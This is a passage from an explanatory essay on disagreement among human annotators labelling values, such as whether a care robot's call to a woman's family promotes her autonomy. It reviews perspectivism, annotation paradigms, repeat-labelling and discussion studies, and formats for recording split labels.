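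An agreement figure can hide this. In the earlier example of 100 robot actions, all ten annotators agreed on 50 actions and split six to four on the other 50. Pairs of annotators therefore match 100% of the time on the first 50 and 47% on the rest, or 73% overall. Of the 1,000 labels, 700 are "promotes" and 300 are "demotes", so chance agreement is 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) and kappa is 0.37. Researchers would call that only "fair" agreement, although nobody made a mistake and the annotators were unanimous on half of the actions.

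### What the view predicts about labels

If Gallie is right, annotators who have the same facts and no definition to follow should disagree more often about fairness than about personal security. Studies of texts give weak support for this. Agreement was lower for equality and justice than for personal security in Homayounirad and colleagues' comparison, and there was a similar gap in the Reddit study. However, the first gap may only reflect how rare the equality label was, and the second is based on few texts. Neither study tested judgements about actions.

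The disagreement should also persist after training that makes annotators more careful or better informed. Training in a definition may hide it, but the same annotators should disagree again when asked for their own opinions without the guide. The steady agreement figures in the ValuesML project are compatible with this view, but the team did not ask its annotators to label texts without the guide.

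Annotators should also be able to give reasons for their labels, and those who disagree should recognise these as reasons about the same value. Someone who clicked the wrong box has no reason to give for that label. In the robot's case, the six who answered "demotes" should be able to explain why the other four think the call promoted the woman's autonomy, and still keep their own answer.

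## The view that disagreement is information

A third view treats the ten annotators' labels as facts about the annotators. Anyone who keeps all ten labels can learn how common each idea of autonomy is and perhaps who holds it. This view doesn't require anyone to settle whether the six or the four use the word properly, which is what they dispute on Gallie's account. The labels are worth keeping as long as people differ in regular ways.

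### Perspectivism

Researchers who train AI systems on human labels call this view perspectivism, and it took its present form in the early 2020s. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak version from a strong one. Weak perspectivists collect several people's judgements of each item but reduce them to one label, by a vote or after a discussion. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels for training and testing, and only their version conflicts with the view that disagreement is error. By these definitions the ValuesML project was weakly perspectivist, since its teams discussed hard cases before a curator chose the label.

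Basile and colleagues argue that a vote makes the majority's opinion look like a fact and hides the people who hold a minority view. A vote also discards information about which cases are hard. A system could use that information to warn people that a case is borderline. They admit that keeping every label has drawbacks. Researchers need more annotators, most training methods expect one label per item, and a system is harder to score when no single answer counts as correct.

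They apply the view to medicine as well as to matters of opinion, and cite a study in which pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides had low agreement (a kappa of only 0.25). But doctors can presumably be wrong about a tumour, so low agreement alone doesn't show that every answer is a legitimate perspective.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different answers cannot all be right. Her term covers ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, real differences of opinion and questions with several correct answers, but not errors such as slips of attention. She says researchers still need a theory of what separates an error from a hard case. "Variation" suits the argument about a multi-party political system, because a text can express several values at once. It suits the care robot less well because "promotes"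 and "demotes" are opposites, so both labels can be right only if the two groups mean different things by autonomy.

### Asking for opinions or imposing a standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue that researchers should decide before they start whether they want annotators' own views. *Descriptive* instructions invite each annotator to apply her own standard, as in an opinion survey. *Prescriptive* instructions tell all annotators to apply the same standard, set out in the guidelines. A sociologist studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive instructions, while a company enforcing its own rules needs prescriptive ones.

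To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and asked them all whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
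| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition agreed with one another no more than people asked for their personal feelings, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Those given the definition had apparently fallen back on their own opinions. The study asked whether texts were hateful, but the same problem could affect value labelling, because many labelling schemes define each value in a sentence. Researchers who use such a scheme may think they are collecting applications of their definition when they are collecting opinions. Röttger and colleagues say datasets that mix the two serve neither purpose well.

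The experiment also suggests how much of the disagreement came from carelessness. In the group with detailed guidelines, 6% of pairs didn't match. If every post had one right answer under those guidelines, and annotators made mistakes independently and at the same rate, an error rate of about 3% would produce that result. In the group that gave personal feelings, drawn from the same pool of people, 26% of pairs didn't match. A similar error rate would explain only a small part of that. But detailed guidelines may also make people more careful, so the error rate in the other groups could have been higher.

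Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who ask annotators for their opinions cannot easily tell a different belief from a mistake, since they have no right answer to check against. Prescriptive instructions also have a weakness, because they cannot cover every case and annotators fill the gaps with personal judgement.

For the care robot, a descriptive question would be whether the call to the family promotes the woman's autonomy as the annotator understands autonomy, and the four who answer "promotes" give useful information. If the question is instead prescriptive, about whether the call promotes autonomy as the guide defines it, those four may be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical framework that allows for both cases, since the true label can be the same for everyone or differ from person to person, and a diagnostic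 for deciding which assumption fits a task better.

Smaller changes in the question can also matter. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit had certain features and others judged whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less willing to say that the outfit broke the code, apparently because they were thinking of the consequences for the wearer. "Demotes autonomy" may also sound like an accusation, so an annotator who likes what the robot did may avoid it.

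### A thousand people and 19 values

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is probably the fullest test of perspectivism on value labels. In the study, 1,079 people in the United States rated posts from X (formerly Twitter) for Schwartz's 19 values. Each person rated 30 posts on a scale from 0 (the post doesn't reflect the value) to 6 (it reflects the value strongly). A post counted as reflecting a value whether it supported or opposed it, so the ratings show which values people saw in a post but not whether they thought the post supported or opposed them.

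The posts came from the feeds of 281 other people, who installed a browser extension that copied what X showed them. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable for annotators. They also used its rough estimates of the values in the remaining posts to include more posts with rare values. This left 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters each.

The raters first practised on four invented posts and could not continue until they got the answers right. They were then tested on four more, each of which clearly did or did not contain a particular value, and those who got fewer than two right had to stop. This test was easy to pass, since someone guessing at random would pass 69% of the time. People who failed two simple attention checks were also excluded.

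Even so, agreement among the raters was low. For example, the writer of one post pointed out that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated the post found concern for all people in it, and nobody found tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some thought the post reminded readers to be humble about what they can tell from appearances.

Some raters explained their answers. For a post announcing that a magnetic storm was about to hit the earth, one rater thought it was kind of the author to let others know, while another wrote about the beauty of the northern lights and linked the post to humility and nature. Another post was about an American football player who thanked a former teacher. Some raters took it to be about loyalty, and others about his success. These raters noticed different things in the same post, and each might have accepted the other's answer. That is closer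 to Plank's "variation" than to a dispute about what humility or achievement is.

### How the agreement was measured

For each post, Epstein and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between one person's 19 ratings and someone else's, and then averaged over posts.

| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| another person | 0.201 |
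| the average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on agreed ratings | 0.294 |
| the trained model, calibrated to the individual | 0.334 |

The measure understates agreement on posts that express few values. Suppose one person gives a single point to caring, another gives a single point to dependability, and both give zero to everything else. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, but the correlation between their ratings is slightly below zero. If both people give zero to every value, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the average. Epstein and colleagues therefore call their figures a conservative lower bound and ask readers to compare them with one another.

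The measure can also overstate agreement. If one person rates three values 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 2, 4 and 6, they agree perfectly by this measure, though they differ about how strongly the post expresses each value.

The rating procedure may also have lowered the correlations. Raters first marked broad groups of values, then saw the narrower values only in the groups they had marked. Two raters who answered an early question differently could therefore end up with different ratings for several values.

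### Calibrating a model to one person

The researchers first trained GPT-4o to predict the average rating. They took 1,000 posts with more than six raters each and used the 600 on which the raters agreed most. The trained model gives the same answer for a post regardless of who is asking.

To adapt this answer to individuals, the researchers needed a short set of questions that would show how a person differs from the average. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts for all 19 values. This gave a table with 570 rows, one for each pairing of a post with a value, and 51 columns, one for each person. The researchers subtracted the average from each row, which left only the differences between people.

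They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. One pattern might be that people who see more tradition than average in a Christmas greeting also see less independent thinking in a political slogan. The first 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the variation. For each pattern, the researchers turned the post and value that stood out most into a question. One question was how far a post about "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism.

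All 1,079 participants in the main study answered these 25 questions after rating their 30 posts. For each value, the researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. Each forest predicted a person's rating of a post from the trained model's 19 predictions for that post and the person's 25 answers. The researchers tested the forests on 1,496 posts they had left out of the training.

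### How much of the gain is personal

The calibrated model matched a person's ratings 66% better than another person's ratings did (0.334 against 0.201), but most of that gain came from training the model, before it had any information about the individual. The trained model reached 0.294, which accounts for 0.093 of the total gain of 0.133. Calibration added only 0.040, so most of the gain isn't evidence that people's differences are regular.

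Someone who thinks disagreement is error would expect the larger part of the gain, because another person's ratings contain that person's own errors and a good estimate of the average contains fewer. Suppose each post had one correct set of ratings and people departed from it at random. If two people's ratings correlated at 0.2, each person's would correlate at roughly 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with the correct ones. A model that predicted the correct ratings perfectly could therefore score higher than the calibrated model did.

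The remaining 0.040 is the part that could show consistent differences between people, because a slip on one post doesn't help predict the same person's rating of another. But some of it may not be personal either. The forests learned from 3,000 posts and the trained model from only 600, so the forests may have improved the model's predictions for everybody. Epstein and colleagues could check this by shuffling the 25 answers among the participants and retraining the forests, but they don't report such a test. Any gain that survived the shuffling would have nothing to do with individuals.

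The 86% figure is also less impressive than it looks. With 51 people, there can be at most 50 separate patterns after removing the averages, and the researchers kept 25. In a table of this size filled with independent random numbers, the first 25 patterns would account for about 62% of the variation. Real ratings would give a higher figure even if people had nothing in common, because most posts have little to do with most values, and a few rows supply much of the variation. If the 570 rows contained only as much independent variation as 100 random ones, the figure would be about 79%. If people had fallen into a few camps, each with its own idea of the values, a few patterns should have been enough. Needing 25 suggests that the differences were more individual, or that many were noise.

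### Which values divided people

Epstein and colleagues also measured the average distance between each person's rating and the mean of the other people's ratings. They treat the values with the largest distances as the most subjective. The last column of the table gives the average rating for posts that GPT-4o had not picked out as examples of the value.

| Value | Average distance from the others' mean | Average rating on other posts |
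|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| Dependability | 1.51 | 1.24 |
| Resources | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The two columns rank the 19 values in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.95). If nearly everyone gives a value zero on nearly every post, nobody can be far from the mean, so the distances mostly show how often people found each value. The average distance for personal security is about twice its average rating, which is close to what we would see if raters seldom found it in the same posts.

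This matters for the prediction from Gallie's account that people will disagree more about fairness than about personal security. The distance for concern for all people, which includes equality and justice, was 1.39, more than three times that for personal security. But raters also found concern for all people about four times as often, so the difference is weak evidence for the prediction at best.

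For 18 of the 19 values, people gave higher ratings to the posts that GPT-4o had picked out as examples of the value than to the other posts. For humility, they gave both kinds of post almost the same rating (1.43 and 1.35). They saw humility defined as "recognizing one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things", which a rater can apply to a storm, a disability or a thank-you to a teacher. People may have understood humility in several ways, or may have marked it without much thought.

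Epstein and colleagues tested whether people's own values could explain why they rated posts differently. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value predicted how they rated posts for it. The eight were dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. The researchers suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 19. However, about half of the relationships they tested were statistically significant, and most of these linked how strongly people held one value to their ratings for a different one. General habits, such as marking many values in every post, could produce that pattern without any projection.

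The ValuesML experts' own values were only weakly linked to their labels. These experts had a long guide and a year of practice, while Epstein's participants had a few minutes of training. A prescriptive scheme may reduce the influence of people's own values, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

### Keeping the careless labels

The obvious objection to perspectivism is that keeping every label means keeping those from people who were tired, confused or clicking at random. Basile and colleagues accept that some variation will come from inattention, and they list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. Fleisig and colleagues think perspectivist methods will have limited use until researchers can check quality without discarding disagreement.

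One reply is that researchers can check annotators without relying on agreement about the hard items. Fleisig and colleagues mention including control items on which no reasonable person could disagree, measuring how long people take, and checking whether they answer related questions consistently. In the care robot's case, a control item might describe a robot that locks a healthy woman in her room. An annotator who says this promotes her autonomy probably isn't reading the questions. The six and the four would both pass, and their disagreement about the telephone call would remain in the data.

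They also argue that filtering by agreement can remove the wrong people. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is "biased" in the statistical sense, and researchers easily move from this to thinking that she is prejudiced or incompetent. But she may differ from the others because she belongs to the community that a post is about and understands it better.

A recent study shows how hard it is to tell the two apart from results alone. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 sets of ratings of English texts, for qualities such as politeness and hatefulness. The more a person disagreed with others, the less accurately the algorithms predicted that person's ratings. On a scale with a range of 100, each standard deviation of extra disagreement added more than 200 to the average squared error. The number of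 ratings a person had given made no significant difference.

Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that the algorithms favour people with popular opinions. If so, methods meant to represent minorities serve them worst. But people who answer at random also disagree with everyone and are hard to predict. We would expect extra ratings to help predict the answers of someone who consistently holds an unusual view, but not those of someone who clicks at random. Extra ratings had no effect, which gives some reason to suspect carelessness. This evidence is weak because the study compared different people and did not add or remove anyone's ratings.

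### Groups do not stand in for individuals

Many perspectivists want to know which groups of people give which labels. Real differences between group averages can still be a poor guide to any one member. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring what an individual is like from the average of her group.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing a person's group helps to predict their labels. In their data, 5,002 people in the United States made about 112,000 judgements of whether online comments were toxic. The basic model learned from each annotator's own labels. A second version added a component shared by all members of a group, with groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third version had the same components, but the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

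The real groups did not significantly improve on the basic model or the random groups. For women, for example, the basic model scored 62.23 out of 100 (higher is better), compared with 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. Orlikowski and colleagues don't conclude that groups are irrelevant, since they tested one characteristic at a time and expect group membership to matter more when the texts are about the groups themselves. Their basic model was also trained on each person's own labels, which left less for group membership to add.

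Some of the same researchers returned to the question in *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025). They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five kinds of judgement about texts, including politeness and offensiveness. This time, including each annotator's age, gender, race and education did improve the model's predictions. But an identifying number alone improved them much more, and adding the personal details to the number made almost no further difference. The details helped mainly with annotators whose combination of details was unique, and so identified them as a number would. When the researchers tested the model on annotators who were not in the training data, neither kind of information helped.

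Fleisig and colleagues reply that researchers should still seek out people from different groups, because the groups deserve to be heard even when they mostly agree, and because they may differ on particular topics. In one hate speech study they cite, race helped predict people's labels, but gender and education did not. A dataset could likewise show that nurses label the robot's call "promotes" more often than residents do. This would be worth knowing, but the robot's designers couldn't learn from it what a particular resident thinks about her own autonomy.

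The 25 questions in Epstein's study avoid this problem because they ask people how they label posts instead of relying on their age or politics. But the researchers held back posts rather than people for the final test, so the forests had already learned from other ratings by the same participants. Few people will give the same 25 answers on a seven-point scale, so the answers may have worked partly as identifying numbers, like the unusual combinations of personal details in the Llama experiment. Epstein and colleagues meant the questions for newcomers, whose labels the system has never seen, but they have not yet shown that 25 answers are enough for newcomers.

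## How error can be told apart from real difference

Researchers want to remove disagreement if they think it is error and keep it if they think it is information. Most datasets probably contain both, and a single label doesn't show whether a disagreement comes from error or a real difference. To find out, researchers can ask the same person again, ask for reasons, let annotators talk to one another, or change one thing in the question.

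### Asking the same person twice

Chew and colleagues split a label into parts that come from the item, the annotator, the combination of the two, and the moment. For ratings on a scale, a simplified version is:

rating = overall average + item effect + annotator effect + annotator-by-item effect + slip

Suppose annotators rate how far each of the care robot's actions promotes the woman's autonomy, from −3 to +3, and the overall average is 0. The call to her family averages −1, so its item effect is −1. Maria rates actions half a point higher on average than the other annotators, so her annotator effect is +0.5. We would expect her to give the call −0.5, but she gives it +2. The extra 2.5 points could be her considered view of this action, a slip, or a mixture. If she gives the call +2 again a month later, that is probably her view, but if she gives it −0.5, the first rating was probably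 a slip.

Recruiting more annotators doesn't separate error from real difference, because each new person's rating also mixes a view with a possible slip. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that differences in labels come largely from individuals reacting differently to certain items, more than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. Unless people label the same items twice, these apparent differences in reaction can include slips.

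For yes-or-no labels, a short calculation separates the two. Suppose people who see an item again repeat their own label 90% of the time, and each label has the same independent chance *e* of being a slip. People repeat themselves if they slip neither time or both times:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.90, so e ≈ 0.05

Two people who really agree about an item will also match 90% of the time. Two people who really differ will match only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 10% of the time. If any two people match on 70% of items overall, and *d* is the share of items on which they really differ, then:

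0.90 × (1 − d) + 0.10 × d = 0.70, so d = 0.25

People's labels differ on 30% of the items, but the people actually disagree on 25%. If people had repeated their own labels only 70% of the time, the 70% match between people would be no evidence of real difference.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. None of the tasks was about values, and the team had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about. On average, people repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, and two people gave the same label 66.7% of the time. The calculation above applies to one task, judging whether a text was offensive, because it had only two options. On that task, people repeated their own label 74.4% of the time and matched one another 68.3% of the time, which implies a slip rate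 of about 15% and real difference on about one text in eight. Without accounting for slips, the rate at which two people disagreed would suggest real difference on nearly one in three. An earlier experiment on hate speech, described in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), found almost the same rate of self-agreement (74.5%).

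Repeats can make people look more consistent than they are, because someone who sees an item again after ten minutes may remember her answer. Two studies that Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues cite found that consistency fell as the gap grew, in one case from minutes to days and in the other from a week to a month. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of responses, and the researchers also reversed the order of each pair the second time, which makes it harder to answer from memory. But even a long delay won't expose a stable misunderstanding. An annotator who thinks "demotes autonomy" means "ranks autonomy below health" will give the same wrong answers next month, and the calculation will count them as real difference.

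An annotator can also be inconsistent without being careless, because she may have changed her mind, or may see two values in a text and choose a different one each time. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its function in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The new labels followed much the same sequence as the old ones but started one step apart. The calculation assumes that slips are independent, and these changes are too orderly for that. It also underestimates real difference if people waver most on the items they disagree about.

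Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues hoped to use repeats to classify individual items. If people disagree with one another but repeat their own labels, the item should be subjective. If they also change their own labels, the item should be ambiguous or difficult, or the labels careless. Two researchers checked this by reading the items and classifying them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks), and the classifications they settled on did not match the patterns of agreement. This attempt to explain particular items failed, but repeats can still help to estimate how much of a dataset's disagreement is real.

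Researchers also have to be careful about treating the annotator effect as bias. In the earlier example of 100 robot actions, four annotators said "promotes" every time, while the other six said it only for the 50 actions that did not involve telling the family. The four said "promotes" 50 percentage points more often overall, which a model of this kind would count as an annotator effect. The gap on the family actions was 100 points, so only the remaining 50 points would appear as an annotator-by-item effect. A researcher who subtracted annotator effects would remove half of a real disagreement about autonomy.

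Researchers face a similar choice when they use software to score annotators' reliability. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that combines each person's agreement with herself and with others, in proportions the researcher sets. The four and the six would score equally if only self-agreement counted, but the four would score lower if agreement with others had any weight.

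Few researchers collect the repeated labels they would need to tell error from real difference this way. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Over a quarter of the 56 did not make clear how long the annotators had waited before labelling the same items again.

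### Asking for reasons

Annotators' reasons for their labels can expose mistakes that can't be seen from the labels alone. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of short texts and decide whether the first text showed the second to be true, false, or neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a sentence explaining each. At least a month later, the same annotators read all 1,933 labels and reasons, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The team counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

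In one pair, the first text said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the second text true, giving the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four annotators later rejected this. Another labeled it false because the first text said 5 or 6 cents. That annotator also withdrew the label, but two of the other three thought the reason made sense. Under the team's rule the "false" label is an error, although a majority vote of the other annotators would have kept it.

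Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8% of all reasons. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. So if we count labels beyond one per item as extra, the annotators who gave them later judged about a third to be mistakes.

In the same data, labels that hardly anyone chose were much more likely than average to be errors, but most were not errors, contrary to a common assumption. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them. Of the top 100, 42 were errors, compared with about 15% of all labels. For most of the 100, someone who had given the label still stood by it.

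Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 for those that annotators upheld when judging their own, and 0.69 for those that the other annotators upheld. The last figure is weak evidence that the remaining labels are right, because removing labels that other people reject will almost certainly raise agreement. The annotators also saw everyone's reasons when they judged their own labels, so some may have withdrawn a label because a colleague's argument persuaded them rather than because they had made a careless mistake. Others may have defended a careless label because they could still think of a reason for it.

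Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgements to see whether the disagreement came from difficult items or from lasting differences between people. They concluded that the disagreement fits individual truths better than a single shared truth, but their figures are more mixed. They had said that if truths were individual, the variance due to who wrote the reason and the variance due to which writer was paired with which judge would both be much larger than the variance between items. The variance was only 0.02 for writers and 0.23 for pairings, compared with 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, came from some judges being stricter than others. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own reasons, which may account for part of the 0.23.

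Even a lasting difference need not be a difference of opinion. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that one of the four VariErr annotators chose "neither" most often, while another chose "false" most often. An annotator who chooses "neither" whenever she is unsure will keep doing so, even if she has no distinctive view of the texts. Chew and colleagues themselves warn that people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, or because specialists understand something that novices don't.

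Asking for reasons can also reveal differences between annotators who chose the same label. According to *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of a similar dataset. In the robot's case, asking for reasons would distinguish annotators who answered "demotes" because of what they mean by autonomy from those who were guessing what the family would do.

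Gallie's account predicts that the six would accept that the four's reason makes sense for "promotes" but keep their own answer. If they did, this would be good evidence that the four had not made a mistake.

### Letting people talk

If someone has overlooked a detail, another annotator can point it out. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks: judging whether product reviews were sarcastic, and using a written definition to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. The team put people who disagreed into groups of three, split two against one, and had them discuss the text in two rounds of written chat under invented names. Each person then privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as settled only if all three people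 chose the same label.

After dropouts, the team analysed 308 groups, whose members had also said why they thought they disagreed. Other things being equal, the odds of settling a disagreement were about a quarter as high when everyone in the group blamed an unclear definition as when nobody did. The drop was similar for contradictory evidence in the text. When everyone said the answer was a matter of personal taste, the odds were about a ninth as high as when nobody did. We would expect these patterns if discussion removes mistakes and leaves differences of interpretation. However, people gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case a matter of taste because they had just failed to settle it. Disagreements about sarcasm were also no harder to settle than those about the sentences, although sarcasm had no written definition.

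People judged sentences with a known answer more accurately after discussion. Merely learning that others disagreed did not noticeably help, though only 26 people took part in that comparison. Hearing the arguments seems to have mattered more than knowing how others voted.

People may still give in to a majority without being persuaded. In 136 groups split two against one, the majority's answer won about half the time. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as a sign that their procedure discouraged people from simply following the majority. But the other half includes groups that reached no agreement, so the result doesn't show whether lone members gave in more often than they persuaded the other two.

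Money may have added to the pressure. Workers earned $1 for each stage, plus $0.50 for each case in which the whole group gave the expert answer, so a group that disagreed on a case could not earn the bonus for it. Groups were also more likely to reach agreement if one member wrote much more than another, which could mean that this member had good arguments or that the others gave up.

A researcher could ask everyone again, alone, a few weeks later, to check who had been persuaded and who had merely yielded. The persuaded should keep their new label, and many of those who yielded should return to the old one. A disagreement that survives discussion needs checking too, since some people are stubborn. One useful sign is whether each side can explain the other's answer.

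### Changing one thing in the question

Researchers can also test a suspected cause by removing it. For the care robot, they could state what the family did after the call, tell annotators to judge from the woman's point of view, or define autonomy in detail. If they give each version to a different random group and one change eliminates most of the disagreement, that change probably removed the main cause.

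The table continues the worked example in which people repeat their own labels 90% of the time. Its figures are invented and cover many items like the robot's call.

| Version of the items | Two people match | Share of items on which they really differ |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 70% | 25% |
| Consequences stated | 74% | 20% |
| Viewpoint stated | 72% | 22.5% |
| Autonomy defined in detail | 88% | 2.5% |

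Most of the disagreement here is about what autonomy means. When people are given the definition, two of them agree almost as often as one person agrees with her own earlier answers, so little real difference remains. The three reductions aren't separate shares of the total, because more than one change can settle the same disagreement. This is why they add up to 30 percentage points, more than the original 25.

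Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve* (2023) proposes a related procedure that treats items differently depending on the apparent source of uncertainty. Their annotation tool scores each item separately for ambiguity and disagreement. If an item is mainly ambiguous, they add more context to it. If people mainly disagree about an item, Chen and Zhang have them discuss it and write new guidelines.

Changing the question can have no effect because annotators ignore the change, as they apparently did with the short definition in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment. A researcher who tried only that definition might have concluded that the disagreement had little to do with the meaning of "hateful". A stated fact can also contain a judgement. "The family respected her wishes" more or less gives annotators the answer about autonomy, whereas "the family telephoned every morning" lets them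 judge for themselves.

When people agree after being given a definition, the definition may have corrected a misunderstanding of the word rather than hidden a different understanding of the value. Someone who had misunderstood the word should keep her new label when researchers later remove the definition and ask for her own opinion.

### Sorting tasks into noise and signal

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest deciding how to treat disagreement from the type of task. They call disagreement *noise* if it hides an item's true label, and *signal* if it arises because annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. They distinguish three types of task:

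| Type of task | Example | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest content: anyone can observe the answer | counting how often a name appears | as noise, to resolve |
| Latent pattern content: guidelines can define the answer well, but some cases remain ambiguous | saying what an image shows | partly as signal, to keep |
| Latent projective content: the answer depends on personal judgement | identifying sexist language | as signal, to keep |

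They then recommend a small pilot study. For each disagreement in the pilot, researchers should ask whether the task design caused it, whether the instructions are wrong or ambiguous, and whether it would disappear with a clearer task or comes from annotators' personal judgement. After fixing what they can, researchers should train annotators with practice items, keep sessions short, and recruit people who resemble the system's future users. If each item has one right answer, they can settle the remaining differences by a vote, a discussion or a tie-breaking annotator. Otherwise they should keep all the answers and test whether a model reproduces their distribution.

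Kraus and Kroll also warn against defining a subjective concept too tightly. They retell the story of researchers who worked so hard to make annotators agree about violence on television that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

In Kraus and Kroll's own case study, a technology company was choosing between two filters meant to stop an AI assistant from answering controversial questions. They took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had blocked, and asked 80 people whether each one called for a subjective or value-based response. Agreement was low (alpha 0.21). They averaged the answers, found that most questions leaned towards "yes", and recommended the stricter filter. No one answered the same question twice, so the low alpha could reflect different views of what counts as value-based, or hesitation between "yes"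 and "maybe". Averaging also discarded the spread of answers, which they advise others to keep.

The procedure sorts whole tasks, but a single task can contain both kinds of disagreement. Labelling the robot's actions for autonomy would probably count as latent projective, so a researcher would keep the answers the four gave about the telephone call. She would also keep the answer of someone who misread the item, unless that person happened to fail a control question.

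### What the tests could add for values

The results above on repeated labelling, reasons and discussion come from judgements about offensiveness, sarcasm and what follows from a text. They don't measure how often people would repeat a value attribution, which could greatly affect how much of the disagreement is noise. Epstein and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.2 between two people's ratings of the values in a post. If a person's ratings correlated at only 0.25 with their own ratings a few weeks later, people's underlying views would correlate at roughly 0.8 (0.2 divided by 0.25), and most of the disagreement would be noise. If the correlation with their own later ratings were 0.8, the underlying views would correlate at only 0.25, and most of the disagreement would be real.

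Homayounirad and colleagues call an argument subjective for a given value if even one annotator labels it differently from the others. Slips alone can trigger this rule. If four annotators really agree and each has a 5% chance of a slip, at least one label will differ in about 19% of cases. Their best software predicted which arguments would divide annotators much better than chance, scoring 0.80 out of 1 (F1) where random guesses scored 0.51. Purely random slips can't be predicted, so the differences must have some pattern. That pattern could still come from error, because people slip more often on confusing texts and software can learn to recognize those texts.

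These studies concern texts. For actions, the evidence most needed is repeated judgments about whether an action promotes a value, with reasons for each. Researchers could ask people whether the robot's call promotes the woman's autonomy and why, then repeat both questions a month later, telling a random half how the family responded. People who had made a careless mistake should correct it in either half. Those who had guessed wrongly about the family's response should change their answers mainly if they were told what it was. Those with a different idea of autonomy should mostly give the same answer and reason as before.

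## How a labelling scheme can record disagreement

Researchers can run tests like these only if a dataset keeps more than one label per item. The label format therefore limits what they can later learn about a disagreement, such as the one over the care robot's call to the family, where six people answered "demotes" and four answered "promotes".

### Ten labels in six formats

| Format | What the dataset contains for the call | What a later user can't recover |
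|---|---|---|
| Majority label | demotes | that anyone disagreed |
| Mean, with "promotes" as +1 and "demotes" as −1 | −0.2 | whether people disagreed or saw a weak effect |
| Distribution | demotes 0.6, promotes 0.4 | who gave which answer, and why |
| Label for each annotator | ten answers, each with the annotator's identifier | why they answered as they did |
| Label for each conception | "left to decide": demotes; "able to go on living one's own life": promotes | how many people hold each conception |
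| Contested flag | demotes, contested | how large the minority was, and what the dispute was about |

A mean of −0.2 looks like a weak effect on the woman's autonomy, though none of the ten people reported one. The mean would also be −0.2 if two people had answered "demotes" and eight "no effect". Storing the standard deviation as well would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.98 for the six–four split and 0.40 for the two–eight split.

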